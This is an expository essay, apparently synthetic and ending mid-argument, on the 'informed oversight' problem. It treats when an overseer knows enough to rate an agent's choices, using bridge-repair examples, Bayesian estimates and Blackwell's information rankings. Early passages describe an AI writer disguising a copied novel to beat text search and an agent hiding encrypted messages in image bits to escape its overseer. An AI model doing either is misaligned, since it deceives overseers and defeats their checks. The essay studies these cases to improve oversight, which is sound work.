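# When an Overseer Knows Enough to Evaluate Another Agent's Choices

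## The question and the concepts it needs

In oversight, one party (the overseer) judges the choices of another (the agent) and rewards, approves or blocks them based on that judgement. For example, a county engineer scores a contractor's proposals for repairing a bridge, and the contractor's fee rises with the score. The contractor has climbed under the deck and looked at the bearing, the steel part on which the span rests. The engineer has not, so she has to score each proposal using the drawings, the maintenance file and a strain gauge reading.

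Whether the overseer's score is a sound guide depends on whether she knows enough to evaluate the proposal. The bridge example suggests that an overseer knows enough when learning what the agent knows would not change her estimates. She may be a much better engineer than the contractor and know far more facts about the bridge, including its traffic, its age and every past repair, but none of this tells her whether the bearing has a crack. If the merit of a proposal depends on the crack, the contractor can see that her score is too high and she cannot. She doesn't need to know everything he knows, however. He also knows where the pigeons nest, and her ignorance of this does no harm because learning it would not change her scores.

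An overseer can also fail by wanting the wrong thing. We assume throughout that the engineer wants what the county ought to want, and that only her knowledge is in doubt.

### Where the question comes from

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what their designers intend), raised the question in two blog posts, *Adequate oversight* and *The informed oversight problem* (2016). He had been arguing for "approval-directed agents", systems that take whichever action their overseer would rate most highly. *Informed oversight* (jessicat, 2016) gave a short formal statement of the problem on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, and linked to both posts. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) made it one of eight problems on a research agenda and credited Christiano as a strong influence on it.

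Training on approval dates back at least to TAMER, a 2009 framework cited by Taylor and colleagues in which a learner pursues a human's short-term approval. They doubt an assumption behind extending this approach to highly capable systems, which is that a smarter party, given time to deliberate, can adequately oversee a simpler one.

Their counterexample is a system trained on human novels to write original ones. By many measures it may be less intelligent than the person judging its work, but it can still copy a novel, perhaps with a simple rewriting scheme that defeats a text search. Anyone who compared the two books would notice the copying, but the judge does not know which book to check. The judge lacks only this one fact, and the system has it. Taylor and colleagues take from Christiano the general diagnosis that some bad actions are easier to carry out than to detect.

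jessicat offers cases in which the overseer's intelligence is even more plainly beside the point. Suppose the task is to fill in part of a Sudoku grid so that the part fits some full solution. The agent solves the puzzle and submits a piece of its answer. The overseer can solve the puzzle too, but most of the solutions it finds do not match the agent's piece, so it cannot tell whether the piece belongs to a solution at all. Or suppose that the valuable outputs are strings that a one-way function produces from inputs beginning with 111. A one-way function is easy to compute and, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to run backwards. The agent picks an input, computes the output and submits it; the overseer sees a string and has no good way of telling whether it qualifies. In these puzzles the overseer lacks no observation of the outside world, only something that the agent found by thinking.

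In the bleakest example, an agent is supposed to draw pictures of cats without hiding messages in them for a third party. In the version that Taylor and colleagues give, the agent could encrypt a message with the third party's public key and hide it in the image's lowest-order bits, which ought to be random. Without the matching private key, the overseer has no effective way to tell these pictures from clean ones. As jessicat notes, it must therefore give them all the same score, so it either rewards hidden messages or withholds reward from honest work. Taylor and colleagues admit that this case is less plausible than the example of the novel. It does isolate the difficulty, though, because a more intelligent overseer still could not detect the messages.

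Some of these examples are harder than others. A reader's comment on Arbital's *Informed oversight* separates them by what the agent could show. An honest agent can justify its answer to the Sudoku or the 111 string by producing the full grid or the input. There is a short proof that a cat picture contains a hidden message but none that it doesn't, and an agent that has hidden a message has little reason to supply that proof.

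Lack of knowledge is also a different problem from lack of time. Taylor and colleagues distinguish informed oversight from scalable oversight, the problem of supervising a lot of machine work when human feedback is expensive. Even if feedback were free, the judge of the novel would still not know which book to fetch.

### States, signals and estimates

To go further than examples one needs a few ideas from probability, and the bridge will serve for all of them.

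A *state* is a full description of everything that matters to the decision and that someone may not know. The bridge has two possible states, one in which the bearing is sound and one in which it is cracked. The value of an action a, written f(a), depends on the state. Suppose the two proposals are worth the following to the county, in thousands of dollars.

| Action a | f(a) if the bearing is sound | f(a) if it has a crack |
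|---|---|---|
| Repaint the bridge | 10 | −20 |
| Replace the bearing | −5 | 15 |

A *prior* is the probabilities that someone assigns to the states before looking at any evidence about the case at hand. If 20 in every 100 bridges of this type and age have a crack in the bearing, a sensible prior for a crack is 20%. Based on the prior alone, repainting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4 on average, and replacement is worth −1. In the simplest models, the overseer and the agent share a prior. Two people with different priors can read the same gauge and still disagree.

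A *signal* is an observation whose value depends on the state, perhaps noisily. For example, the strain gauge might give an alarm on 80% of bridges with a cracked bearing and on 20% of sound ones. These rates describe how the gauge relates to the bearing, but *Comparisons of Signals* (Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica, 2024) also includes in the definition how a signal correlates with other signals. If two equally accurate gauges take their reading from the same sensor, the second adds nothing to the first, but if each has its own sensor, the second is worth consulting. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't determine what one party would learn from the other. O denotes everything the overseer observes, and S denotes everything the agent observes.

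The *conditional expectation* of f(a) given O, written E[f(a) | O], is the average value of the action under probabilities updated on what the overseer saw. Of 100 bridges, 20 have a crack, and the gauge gives an alarm for 16 of them. It also gives an alarm for 16 of the 80 sound bridges. An alarm therefore means an even chance of a crack, and the engineer's estimates become −5 for repainting and 5 for replacement. Of the 68 bridges with no alarm, 64 are sound, so the estimates become (64 × 10 − 4 × 20) / 68, or about 8.2, for repainting and about −3.8 for replacement.

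The average of the two scores for repainting, weighted by how often each reading occurs, is 4, the same as under the prior. Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica (2021) remark in *Information Hierarchies* that, in general, further evidence cannot change a belief on average. The engineer can expect the gauge to change her estimate, but before she reads it she cannot expect the estimate to rise or fall on average.

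The last idea is a way to represent what someone knows. The textbook chapter *A Model for Knowledge* starts from the assumption that, besides the true state of affairs, there are other possible ones, or *worlds*, and that a person may not have enough information to tell which world is the actual one. The bridge example needs four worlds: sound and quiet, sound with an alarm, crack and quiet, crack with an alarm. By reading the gauge, the engineer can tell the quiet worlds from the alarm worlds, but she cannot tell apart the worlds within either group. This grouping is a *partition*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Common Knowledge* define as a collection of sets that do not overlap and together cover every world. A person knows a fact when it holds in every world of the group that contains the actual one. When the gauge is quiet, the engineer knows that it is quiet,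 but she does not know that the bearing is sound, because her group includes a world with a crack.

Noisy signals can also be represented as partitions. Brooks and colleagues, following a 1978 construction by Green and Stokey, attach a random number between 0 and 1 to each state, so that the state and the number together determine what a signal shows. For example, the gauge gives an alarm if the number is below 0.8 when there is a crack, or below 0.2 when the bearing is sound. Every signal is then a partition of the same set of worlds. Overlaying two partitions shows how the signals correlate, and hence what each party can infer about the bridge and about the other's beliefs.

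It also exposes an ambiguity in the phrase "better informed". Brooks and colleagues distinguish having more accurate information about the state from observing everything the other party observes plus something more. Suppose that the contractor has examined the bearing but never seen the gauge. His information about the bearing is perfect and hers is not, but she knows the gauge reading and he does not. Each partition therefore separates worlds that the other groups together. If he reads the gauge as well, his partition has one world in each group and *refines* hers, meaning that every group of his lies inside a group of hers. He knows everything she knows only in this second case. Similarly, an overseer with more accurate evidence than the agent may still be missing something the agent has seen.

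### Rewarding the agent with the overseer's estimate

The 2016 texts share a simple set-up. The agent observes S and chooses an action a. The overseer observes a and O and estimates f(a), ideally as E[f(a) | O], and this estimate is the agent's reward. In jessicat's notation, a strong agent B oversees a weak agent A. A produces an action y and receives the reward B(y), while the action's true value is U(y), where U is B's own utility function. Using the overseer's utility function assumes that the overseer wants the right thing.

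The reward is an estimate rather than the outcome itself because the outcomes of many actions are discovered too late or never. A cracked bearing can hold for years, and a copied novel may never be detected. If the overseer sees some early results before settling the reward, those results count as part of O.

Suppose the gauge is quiet, both parties can read it, and the contractor finds a crack. He knows that repainting is worth −20 and replacement 15, but the engineer scores repainting at 8.2 and replacement at −3.8. A contractor who wants the higher score proposes repainting. He would have proposed the same thing for a sound bearing, so she can't infer from the proposal what he found. She has made no error of reasoning. Her estimates are right on average across all the bridges with quiet gauges, but they are badly wrong for 4 in 68, and the contractor knows which 4. The county similarly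 loses when the gauge gives an alarm over a sound bearing and he proposes a needless replacement. Over 100 such bridges, the county gets an average of 7.2 per bridge, compared with the 11 it would get if he acted on what he saw.

jessicat's condition for avoiding this is that B(y) be an *efficient* estimate of U(y) relative to A. The term comes from Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, where an estimator is epistemically efficient relative to you if you cannot predict a directional bias in its estimates. The article's main analogy is the short-term price of a heavily traded stock, which can be wrong although hardly anyone can reliably say in which direction. Another illustration is a superintelligent machine estimating the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. It will not get the number exactly right, but you should not expect it to be 10% too high, because any reasoning that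 led you to expect this would be open to the machine as well, and it would already have made the correction. In oversight the estimator is the overseer, and the party looking for a bias is the agent. If the agent can find none, then, as jessicat puts it, maximising B(y) is equivalent to maximising U(y) from the agent's perspective.

Efficiency in this sense is always relative to somebody. On the quiet day the engineer's score for repainting is about 28 too high, and the contractor knows it, so her score is not efficient relative to him. It is efficient relative to a colleague in her office who has seen only the gauge. It would also be efficient relative to the contractor if he had stayed on the road and never looked at the bearing, even though the crack would still be there and the score would be just as wrong. An overseer can therefore meet the condition without being accurate, as long as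 the agent cannot foresee her errors.

How much this condition demands is open to dispute. One commenter on Arbital's article reads epistemic efficiency relative to X as roughly "smarter in every way than X", and objects that people usually discuss systems that are smarter only in some ways. That reading is too strong for oversight, because the overseer has to match the agent only on what bears on the value of the actions the agent might propose. But being smarter in general does not make up for missing a relevant fact, and jessicat thinks the condition is hard to meet even for a smarter overseer, because the agent "may think thoughts B [the overseer] does not" while choosing y.

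## When the agent's information would not change the overseer's estimate

jessicat's requirement concerns what the agent can foresee. A more demanding condition concerns the overseer's own estimate, which should stay where it is if she learns everything the agent knows. For every action a that the agent might propose,

E[f(a) | O, S] = E[f(a) | O].

The left side is the rating the overseer would give if she had the agent's evidence as well as her own, and the right side is her actual rating. We call this equation the *no-change condition*.

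The two sides have to agree for every combination of readings that can occur. Agreement on average is not enough, because it always holds, and it did not protect the county on the day of the quiet gauge.

### Why the condition gives the agent the right incentive

Suppose that the contractor has seen S, knows how the engineer rates proposals, and wants the highest rating he can expect. He may not know O. For each action he therefore averages over the ratings she might give, using the probabilities he holds after seeing S:

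expected rating of a = E[ E[f(a) | O] | S ].

The no-change condition lets us put E[f(a) | O, S] in place of the inner term, which gives

E[ E[f(a) | O, S] | S ] = E[f(a) | S].

This last step follows from the law of iterated expectation, which implies that seeing O as well could not change his estimate on average. The right side is his best estimate of the action's value, so the action with the highest expected rating is also the one he believes is worth most. This holds even if he does not care about the county at all.

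The derivation needs a common prior. If the contractor started from different odds than the engineer, he would weight her possible ratings differently, and the last step would fail.

It also needs care when the action affects what the overseer sees, as when early results come in before she settles the fee. Poh and Horvitz (2013), in *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value*, face the same difficulty when calculating what a fact is worth to someone about to decide. Their method does not allow a fact to depend on the decision, so they replace any such fact with a description of how it would turn out under each choice. We can do the same here. If O stands for what the overseer would observe after a given action, the derivation applies to each action separately. But the condition must then hold even for an action that conceals evidence, and it will often fail in that case because S can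 still contain the information missing from O.

### A survey, a bad copy and a test hole

Suppose the ground under a planned footbridge is equally likely to be good or bad. The engineer has a survey, O, which is right 90% of the time. The contractor has a report, S, which is right 70% of the time. The contractor can propose a risky design with shallow footings, worth 1 if the ground is good and 0 if it is bad, or a safe design with deep piles, worth 0.65 either way. The expected value of the risky design is therefore the probability that the ground is good.

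In version A, the contractor's report is a careless clerk's copy of her survey. On a quarter of sites, whatever the ground is like, the clerk writes down the opposite result. The copy is right when the survey is right and the clerk copies it correctly, or when the survey is wrong and the clerk reverses it, so its accuracy is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70.

In version B, the contractor has dug a test hole. His result is also right 70% of the time, but it is independent of the survey's result once we fix the state of the ground.

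| Survey O | Report S | A: how often | A: chance of good ground | B: how often | B: chance of good ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | good | 37.5% | 0.90 | 33% | 0.955 |
| good | bad | 12.5% | 0.90 | 17% | 0.794 |
| bad | good | 12.5% | 0.10 | 17% | 0.206 |
| bad | bad | 37.5% | 0.10 | 33% | 0.045 |

The entry of 0.955 is 315/330. Of 1,000 sites, 500 are good, and both results are good on 315 of those (500 × 0.9 × 0.7). Both results are also good on 15 of the 500 bad sites, so 315 of the 330 sites with two good results are in fact good.

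In version A, the engineer's estimate after a good survey is 0.90 whatever the contractor's copy shows. She already has the original, so any difference between the two would only mean that the clerk made a copying error, and the no-change condition holds. In version B, her estimate after a good survey is also 0.90, but learning the test hole result would change it to 0.955 or 0.794, so the condition fails.

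Suppose a contractor's report is good. In both versions he puts the chance of good ground at 0.70, so the risky design is the better proposal. In version A he expects her survey to be good with probability 0.75, so his expected rating for the risky design is 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.70, and he proposes it. In version B he expects a good survey with probability 0.66, which lowers the expected rating to 0.66 × 0.90 + 0.34 × 0.10 = 0.628. The safe design, deep piles, would certainly be rated 0.65, so he proposes it even though he believes it is the worse choice.

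When his report is bad, the contractor correctly proposes the safe design in both versions. Over many sites, the county therefore averages 0.675 with the contractor who has a bad photocopy and 0.65 with the one who dug a hole. The second contractor brought new evidence to the project, but the reward scheme made the county worse off as a result.

The engineer's rating is systematically off because her survey is noisy and she shifts her estimate towards the prior of one half. She shifts it just as much on sites where the contractor has good reason to be confident. If his probability of good ground is p, his expected rating for the risky design in version B is 0.18 + 0.64p. He won't propose it until p passes about 0.73, although it is the better choice from 0.65 upwards.

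The distortion can also favor risk. Suppose the safe design were worth only 0.35. A contractor with a bad report estimates that the risky design is worth 0.30, so he should avoid it. But he expects it to get a rating of 0.372, so he proposes it.

This assumes that the engineer rates the proposal without asking why he made it. She could instead treat the proposal as evidence. If she expects him to propose the risky design only after a good report, she will rate it at 0.955 or 0.206, depending on her survey. He then expects a rating of 0.70 if his report is good and about 0.46 if it is bad, so he has reason to follow that rule. This fixes version B, but only if she guesses his rule correctly. Under the no-change condition she doesn't need to guess, because the proposal can reveal nothing beyond S, and learning S would not change her estimate.

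We cannot tell the two versions apart from accuracy figures alone, as with the two gauges that might share a sensor. In both versions, the survey is right 90% of the time and the report 70%, and the survey alone is worth at least as much as the report alone for any decision (Blackwell dominance). Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, makes the same point with continuous quantities. An unknown θ has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. One party sees X, which is θ plus noise of variance 1, and another sees X′, which is θ plus noise of variance 2. If the noise in X′ is the noise in X with a further disturbance added, the best estimate of θ from both is X/2, the same as from X alone. If the two noises are independent, the best estimate from both is 0.4X + 0.2X′.

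A diagram can sometimes show whether the agent's evidence could change the overseer's estimates. Arrows run from each variable to those that depend on it directly. In version A, they run from the ground to the survey and from the survey to the copy, so the only route from the ground to the contractor's report passes through the survey, which the engineer has read. In version B, the test hole has its own arrow from the ground. The general rule, called *d-separation*, is that the agent's evidence cannot change the overseer's estimates if what she observes blocks every route between that evidence and the value of the actions. Poh and Horvitz use this rule to rank facts by how useful they would be to a decision-maker, without any numbers. A fact is useless to the decision-maker if its only route to the payoff is through the decision, as with the contractor's knowledge of the pigeons.

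### Stronger and weaker conditions

The no-change condition is one of several related conditions. The list orders them from strongest to weakest, so each implies the ones below it.

| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Refinement | O includes everything that S shows |
| Sufficiency | Given O, learning S leaves the probability of every state unchanged |
| No change | Given O, learning S leaves the estimated value of every available action unchanged |
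| Same best action | Some action that the overseer can pick from O alone is still best given both O and S |

Although refinement is the simplest condition to describe, it is the hardest to meet. An overseer would come close if she could watch the agent's thought processes, a remedy that jessicat considers. Sufficiency is a weaker condition, as Version A shows. The engineer does not know what the contractor's copy shows, since a quarter of the copies are wrong, but she would learn nothing about the ground by finding out.

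The difference matters once there is a third source of evidence. Suppose the same clerk also types up a laboratory's soil analysis for the engineer. The laboratory is never wrong, but whenever the clerk reverses the contractor's copy, he reverses the analysis too. The engineer now has a survey that is right 90% of the time and a typed analysis that is right 75% of the time. If she saw the contractor's copy, she could compare it with her survey and learn whether the clerk had reversed both documents. The copy, worthless on its own, would then let her correct the analysis and know the state of the ground for certain. If the copy had been in her file from the start, no further evidence could have given the contractor this advantage.

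Brooks and colleagues show that one signal is more valuable than another, whatever the decision and whatever other signals are available, exactly when each reading of the better signal either settles the state completely or includes what the other signal shows. They call this condition *reveal-or-refine*. Without it, a sufficient signal may not remain sufficient once a third signal is added. Whitmeyer and Williams (2024), in *Strong Dominance for Dynamic Signals*, extend the result to evidence that arrives over time and find that the condition must then hold in every period. An overseer who checks on a long project therefore has to keep up with the agent throughout. If she has to make a decision in March, it doesn't help that she will have his files by December.

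The no-change condition is weaker than sufficiency because it concerns only the available actions. In the older bridge example, the chance of a crack is one half when the gauge gives an alarm. Suppose the contractor knows at which end of the bearing any crack would form, while the engineer considers both ends equally likely. Learning which end would change her beliefs about the state, but her estimates would stay at −5 for repainting and 5 for replacing the bearing.

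Then someone suggests patching the left end, which is worth 25 if the crack is there and −10 otherwise. The engineer rates the patch at −1.25, but if she knew that any crack would be on the left, she would rate it at 7.5, above replacement. The condition held for the original list of proposals, but adding the patch makes it fail. This is a weakness wherever an agent can invent actions nobody had listed. Only sufficiency guarantees that the condition will hold whatever actions are added. An action worth 1 in one state and 0 in every other has an estimated value equal to the probability of that state. So if the agent's information would not change the overseer's estimate of any possible action, it would not change the overseer's beliefs about the state either.

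*Privacy-Constrained Signals* (Xu and Zhao, 2025) applies a condition of nearly the same form to the design of data releases. It considers a state that might include a consumer's gender, race, willingness to pay and past records, of which gender and race are sensitive. The procedure first releases some permitted information about the sensitive part. A second release can then reveal a great deal about willingness to pay, but it must leave beliefs about the sensitive part exactly where the first release put them, whatever either release contains. In oversight, the value of the available actions corresponds to the sensitive part, and the agent may know any number of other things. The no-change condition is slightly less strict than the paper's because it fixes only the average value. If the engineer expects a new coating to be middling and the contractor learns that it will be either superb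 or useless, the engineer's rating stays the same as long as the average does.

The requirement in the last row of the table is only that the best action stay the same. *Revelation Control* (Wang, 2026) states this condition exactly, as part of a theory of when it is worthwhile to train a model briefly just to learn how it will respond. With a finite list of actions, finer information has no value if and only if one can already use the coarser information to choose an action that the finer information would also recommend.

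The simplest case is approval at a threshold. Suppose that in version B the engineer approves the risky design if she thinks the chance of good ground is above some threshold.

With the bar at 0.75, the contractor's report cannot change her decision. After a good survey her estimate is 0.90, and his report would move it to 0.955 or 0.794, both above the bar. After a bad survey her estimate is far below the bar whatever he reports. His report changes her estimate every time, but it cannot change her decision at any bar between 0.206 and 0.794. With the bar at 0.85, a bad report after a good survey lowers her estimate from 0.90 to 0.794, so she refuses instead of approving. This happens on 17% of sites.

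Wang also gives a formula for the value of the finer information when there are two options. Suppose the alternative is worth 0.85, the bar. After a good survey, there is a 0.66 probability of a good report, which would put the risky design 0.105 ahead, and a 0.34 probability of a bad one, which would put it 0.056 behind. Multiplying each margin by its probability gives 0.069 and 0.019. The report is worth the smaller figure, 0.019, because that is the expected loss the overseer avoids by switching to the alternative after a bad report. After a bad survey, no report can move the estimate across the bar, so the smaller figure is zero. Half of all surveys are good, so the report is worth a little under 0.01 per site on average. At a bar of 0.75, it is worth nothing.

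This weakest condition is enough for an overseer who makes the decision herself, including by approving or blocking the agent's choice, but not for one who rewards the agent according to her rating. In version B, with the safe design worth 0.65, the contractor's report could never change the engineer's choice between the designs, yet her ratings led him to the wrong proposal. This happened because he has to choose before reading the survey, whereas she would choose after reading it. If he could read it first too, he would know her rating in advance, and whenever the weakest condition holds, the action she rates highest would also be the best one on their joint evidence.

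Even for approval, the weakest condition can hold for one decision and fail for the next. Wang warns that a summary may support the right action now but lose distinctions that matter after the action is taken. The engineer doesn't need the test hole result to approve shallow footings at a bar of 0.75, but she will want it if she must decide a year later whether to add a second deck at a bar of 0.85, and it may no longer be available.

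### What correct incentives require

The agent can choose well even if the overseer does not meet the no-change condition. The overseer's error on an action is her rating minus the action's true value. Given S, the agent's forecast of this error is the rating he expects minus his own best estimate of the value. If the forecast is zero for every action, as jessicat's efficiency condition requires, the rating he expects equals his best estimate, so his incentive is right. The no-change condition guarantees a forecast of zero, but the forecast can be zero in other situations too.

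The incentive only requires the agent to expect the same error for every action, even if that error is not zero. Suppose the contractor discovers that the engineer has overestimated the traffic on the bridge, so that every repair is worth 3 less than she thinks. He gains nothing from knowing this, because every score is too high by the same amount and the order of the proposals stays the same. But the error must also be the same for doing nothing. If "leave the bridge alone" is always scored at zero, a contractor who knows that repairs score 3 too high will propose some that are not worth making.

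In version B, the contractor with a good report expects an error of −0.072 on the risky design and none on the safe one. He believes the risky design is better by only 0.05, so the error reverses his choice. If the safe design had been worth 0.60, he would have made the right proposal despite the error. In general, if the errors he expects on any two actions differ by at most d, he gives up at most d, by his own estimate, when he chooses the action with the highest expected rating. An overseer can therefore tolerate small predictable errors as long as the decisions are not close or the losses are small.

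She cannot find these errors by checking her own work. The Alignment Research Center's *Research update* describes a related idea, the principle of unpredictable errors, for algorithms that estimate a mathematical expression from a set of arguments. In its simplest form, the principle requires that the algorithm's estimate of its own error, given the same arguments, be zero. The Center calls this property iterated estimation and discusses important drawbacks of using it to formalize the principle. An ideal Bayesian overseer always has the corresponding property, because her expected error given O is zero, but oversight requires the error to be unpredictable given S.

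A commenter on Arbital's article on efficiency argues that a superintelligence would also pass the harder test. It would correct any bias it knew about, and it would be better than people at predicting what error remained in its own estimates. So it would already have predicted and removed any error that people could predict. The argument depends on its second premise, which treats predicting errors as a matter of skill. But the contractor can predict the engineer's error without special skill, because he has seen the crack.

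An agent can have the right incentives even when the overseer's ratings are much less accurate than the pair's joint judgement would be. Suppose the engineer sees one fair coin and the contractor sees another, and an action is worth 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match. In practice, the coins might represent the thread of the nuts in the county's store and the thread of the bolts on the contractor's truck. After seeing her coin, the engineer rates the action at one half. After seeing his, the contractor also values it at one half and expects her to rate it at one half. He cannot predict her error at all, so the incentive is as good as it can be. Yet her rating is always wrong by one half, and if they pooled what they know, they would both know whether the value is 0 or 1.

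Suppose they have a safe alternative worth 0.6. Given what he knows, the contractor is right to propose it every time, so the county gets 0.6. If they could see both coins, they would take the action when the coins differed and the alternative otherwise, for an average of 0.8. Here the overseer's best action depends on S, although her error is unpredictable. In version B, with the safe design at 0.65, her error was predictable but her best action did not depend on S, so neither property implies the other.

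*Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo et al., 2021) uses the same example to show that two parties can agree and still be far from the truth. Alice and Bob each hold a random bit and estimate the probability that the bits differ. They agree on one half from the start, and hearing each other's estimates teaches them nothing. An engineer who asks the contractor only for his estimate, and finds that it matches hers, learns equally little about what he knows.

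Frongillo and colleagues attribute the problem to signals that are *complements*, meaning that each is worth more to someone who already has the other. With the coins, learning the contractor's coin reduces the average squared error of an estimate by 0.25 for someone who has seen the engineer's coin, but does not reduce it for someone who has not. Signals are *substitutes* when each is worth less to someone who already has the other. In version B, the test hole reduces the average squared error by 0.04 for someone with no other evidence, and by less than 0.006 for someone who has read the survey. Frongillo and colleagues prove that if signals are substitutes in a suitably strict sense, two parties whose estimates are close to each other are also close to the estimate they would reach by pooling all their information. Comparing estimates then tests whether the overseer is missing something,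 and it takes little effort. With complements, the two estimates can match exactly even when she is missing everything that matters.

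## Why a better-informed overseer can still learn from the agent

In version B of the footbridge example, the engineer's survey was at least as useful as the contractor's test hole for every decision, yet she still had something to learn from him. In statistics and economics, being "better informed" usually means having information that is at least as useful as someone else's for every decision. The statistician David Blackwell worked out the conditions for this in 1951 and 1953. An overseer can be better informed in this sense without meeting the no-change condition.

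### Blackwell's theorem

QuantEcon's online lecture with code, *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, gives numbers for a signal with three readings. The signal could come from a probe pushed into the ground.

| | Firm | Medium | Soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good ground | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Bad ground | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Suppose that a technician passes on the result only as "pass" or "fail", and tosses a coin when the reading is medium.

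| Probe reading | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Firm | 1 | 0 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Soft | 0 | 1 |

On good ground a pass has probability 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.75, and on bad ground 0.25. The technician's report is a garbling of the probe, and the second table is its *garbling matrix*. Each row adds up to 1. The entries don't depend on the ground, because the technician looks only at the probe.

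If good and bad ground are equally likely, a firm reading raises the chance of good ground to 6/7, or about 0.86, while a pass raises it only to 0.75. Adding more randomness to the report can produce beliefs between 0.25 and 0.75 but none outside that range, so nobody can use the report to recover the reading.

By Blackwell's theorem, one signal is worth at least as much as another for every prior and every decision exactly when some garbling matrix turns the first signal's table into the second's.

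One direction of the proof is easy. Someone who sees the better signal can apply the garbling matrix to it to simulate the worse signal, then follow whatever rule they would have used with the real one. In each state, they do exactly as well on average as someone who has the worse signal.

Conversely, if no garbling matrix can turn O's table into S's, there is a decision for which S is worth more than O. The tables one can get by garbling O form a convex set, since tossing a coin to choose between two garblings is itself a garbling. S's table lies outside this set, so a flat surface separates the two. The equation of the surface gives a number for each combination of a state and a reading of S. The decision has one action for each reading of S, and its payoffs are these numbers, adjusted for the prior. Someone who sees S and takes the matching action gets more on average than anyone can get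 with O, because every rule for choosing actions from O is itself a garbling matrix.

When there are only two states, a simpler test is enough. QuantEcon's lecture reduces the comparison to choices between a risky option, worth 1 in one state and 0 in the other, and a safe option worth t. If O is at least as useful as S at every t from 0 to 1, it is at least as useful for every decision. For the footbridge, this means comparing O and S at every level of confidence the engineer might require before approving shallow footings.

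Blackwell calls this relation "sufficient", but he means something different from sufficiency as defined earlier. His relation requires only that some garbling of O would have the same accuracy as S, while the earlier definition concerns the actual S.

### What the two tables leave out

Neither signal's table shows how often both signals are wrong at the same time. The clerk's copy in version A and the test hole in version B have the same table, so the same garbling matrix turns the survey's table into either one. In version A, the matrix describes how the clerk actually copies the survey. In version B, it shows only that the engineer could use her survey and some dice to fake a test hole result with the right accuracy. The real test hole result can still teach her something, although a fake one made this way would not.

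In version C, the survey is still 90% accurate and the contractor's report 70%, but they never err on the same site. Both are right on 60% of sites, only the survey is right on 30%, and only the report is right on 10%. When they agree, they must both be right, so an engineer who read both would know the ground for certain on 60% of sites. When they disagree, the survey is right three times in four. Blackwell's ranking is the same as before. Depending on the version, the contractor could add anything from no information to certainty on most sites.

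The University of York's seminar abstract *Comparisons of Signals with Emir Kamenica (Chicago)* (2024) uses "experiment" for a description that omits these correlations and "signal" for one that includes them. Unlike two experiments, two signals therefore determine what someone would know after seeing both.

Blackwell's ranking always leaves open the possibility that the higher-ranked overseer knows everything the agent knows. *Information Hierarchies* (Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica, 2022) recounts Green and Stokey's 1978 proof that whenever one experiment ranks above another, there is a pair of signals with those accuracies in which the first refines the second. In version A, putting the clerk's copy in the engineer's file would be enough to achieve this. But an overseer who knows only the accuracy figures cannot tell whether she is in that position or in version C.

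### Five ways to be better informed

Once we account for correlation, "better informed" can mean several different relations. The table lists them from strongest to weakest, and each implies the ones below it. The last column gives a case that meets the condition in its row but not the one above.

| Relation of O to S | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Refinement | O includes everything S shows | The engineer has the contractor's report in her file |
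| Reveal-or-refine | Each reading of O settles the state or includes what S shows | She has a perfect X-ray of the bearing but did not hear his hammer test |
| Sufficiency | Given O, learning S does not change beliefs about the state | She has the survey and he has the clerk's copy |
| Martingale dominance | Among cases where S leads to a given belief, the beliefs based on O average to that same belief | Each has one coin, and the state is whether the coins differ |
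| Blackwell dominance | O alone is worth at least as much as S alone for every decision | She has the survey and he has the test hole |

*Information Hierarchies* ranks four conditions from strongest to weakest as refinement, sufficiency, martingale dominance and Blackwell dominance. Reveal-or-refine implies sufficiency because seeing S cannot change an overseer's beliefs about the state if she already knows the state or has already seen S.

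Oversight requires sufficiency if the agent may propose any action, and the no-change condition if the list of actions is fixed. Blackwell dominance is not enough in either case.

Martingale dominance comes close to what the incentive requires. In version B, after a good test hole result, the contractor expected the engineer's estimate to be lower than his own. Martingale dominance rules out such a gap. It holds in the two-coin example, where the contractor could not predict the engineer's error.

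Martingale dominance can hold even when the agent can predict the overseer's error, because it averages over all the cases in which the agent holds the same belief about the state. Suppose the contractor has never looked at the bridge bearing, but knows on which days the strain gauge is stuck on quiet. This happens at random on one day in ten, and the gauge's known error rates already allow for it. He puts the chance of a crack at 20% whether or not the gauge is stuck. The engineer's belief also averages 20% over all days, so martingale dominance holds. On a stuck day, however, he knows that she will rate repainting at 8.2, while he thinks it is worth 4. He can exploit her score because he knows something about her evidence, even though he has learned nothing about the bearing. Sufficiency correctly fails here, because if she has a quiet reading and learns that the gauge is stuck, she will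 raise her estimate of the chance of a crack.

New evidence can also undo sufficiency, as the typed soil analysis showed, and the same is true of the two relations below it in the table. Brooks and colleagues (2024) show that requiring any of the three to hold whatever other signals are available amounts to requiring reveal-or-refine. An overseer who cannot foresee what other evidence she will receive therefore needs reveal-or-refine, the second row of the table.

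Timing can also reverse a Blackwell ranking. Whitmeyer and Williams adapt an example in which a decision-maker prefers to see the less informative of two tests first. The state is "right" with probability 0.8 and "left" otherwise. One test is correct 3/4 of the time and the other 2/3, and waiting for the second test makes her slightly worse off. She chooses "right" only if both tests point that way, so she stops if the first test points left. Her final choice is the same in either order, but the weaker test points right in 60% of cases and the stronger one in 65%, so she waits for a second test less often if she starts with the weaker one.

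### More than one overseer

With two parties, a Blackwell ranking can always come from signals in which the higher-ranked party knows everything the other knows. Brooks and colleagues show that this is not always possible with four. Suppose a chief engineer ranks above two deputies, who both rank above a site inspector. All four want to know whether a bearing has a crack, and they start from even odds. The following figures have the properties the argument uses.

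| Party | Possible beliefs that there is a crack, and how often each occurs |
|---|---|
| Chief | 0 (37.5%), 1/2 (25%), 1 (37.5%) |
| First deputy | 1/6 (50%), 1/3 (12.5%), 1 (37.5%) |
| Second deputy | 0 (37.5%), 2/3 (12.5%), 5/6 (50%) |
| Inspector | 1/6 (50%), 5/6 (50%) |

Each superior's information is worth at least as much as each subordinate's for every decision. Suppose each superior also knows everything their subordinates know, and consider a day when the inspector's belief is 1/6.

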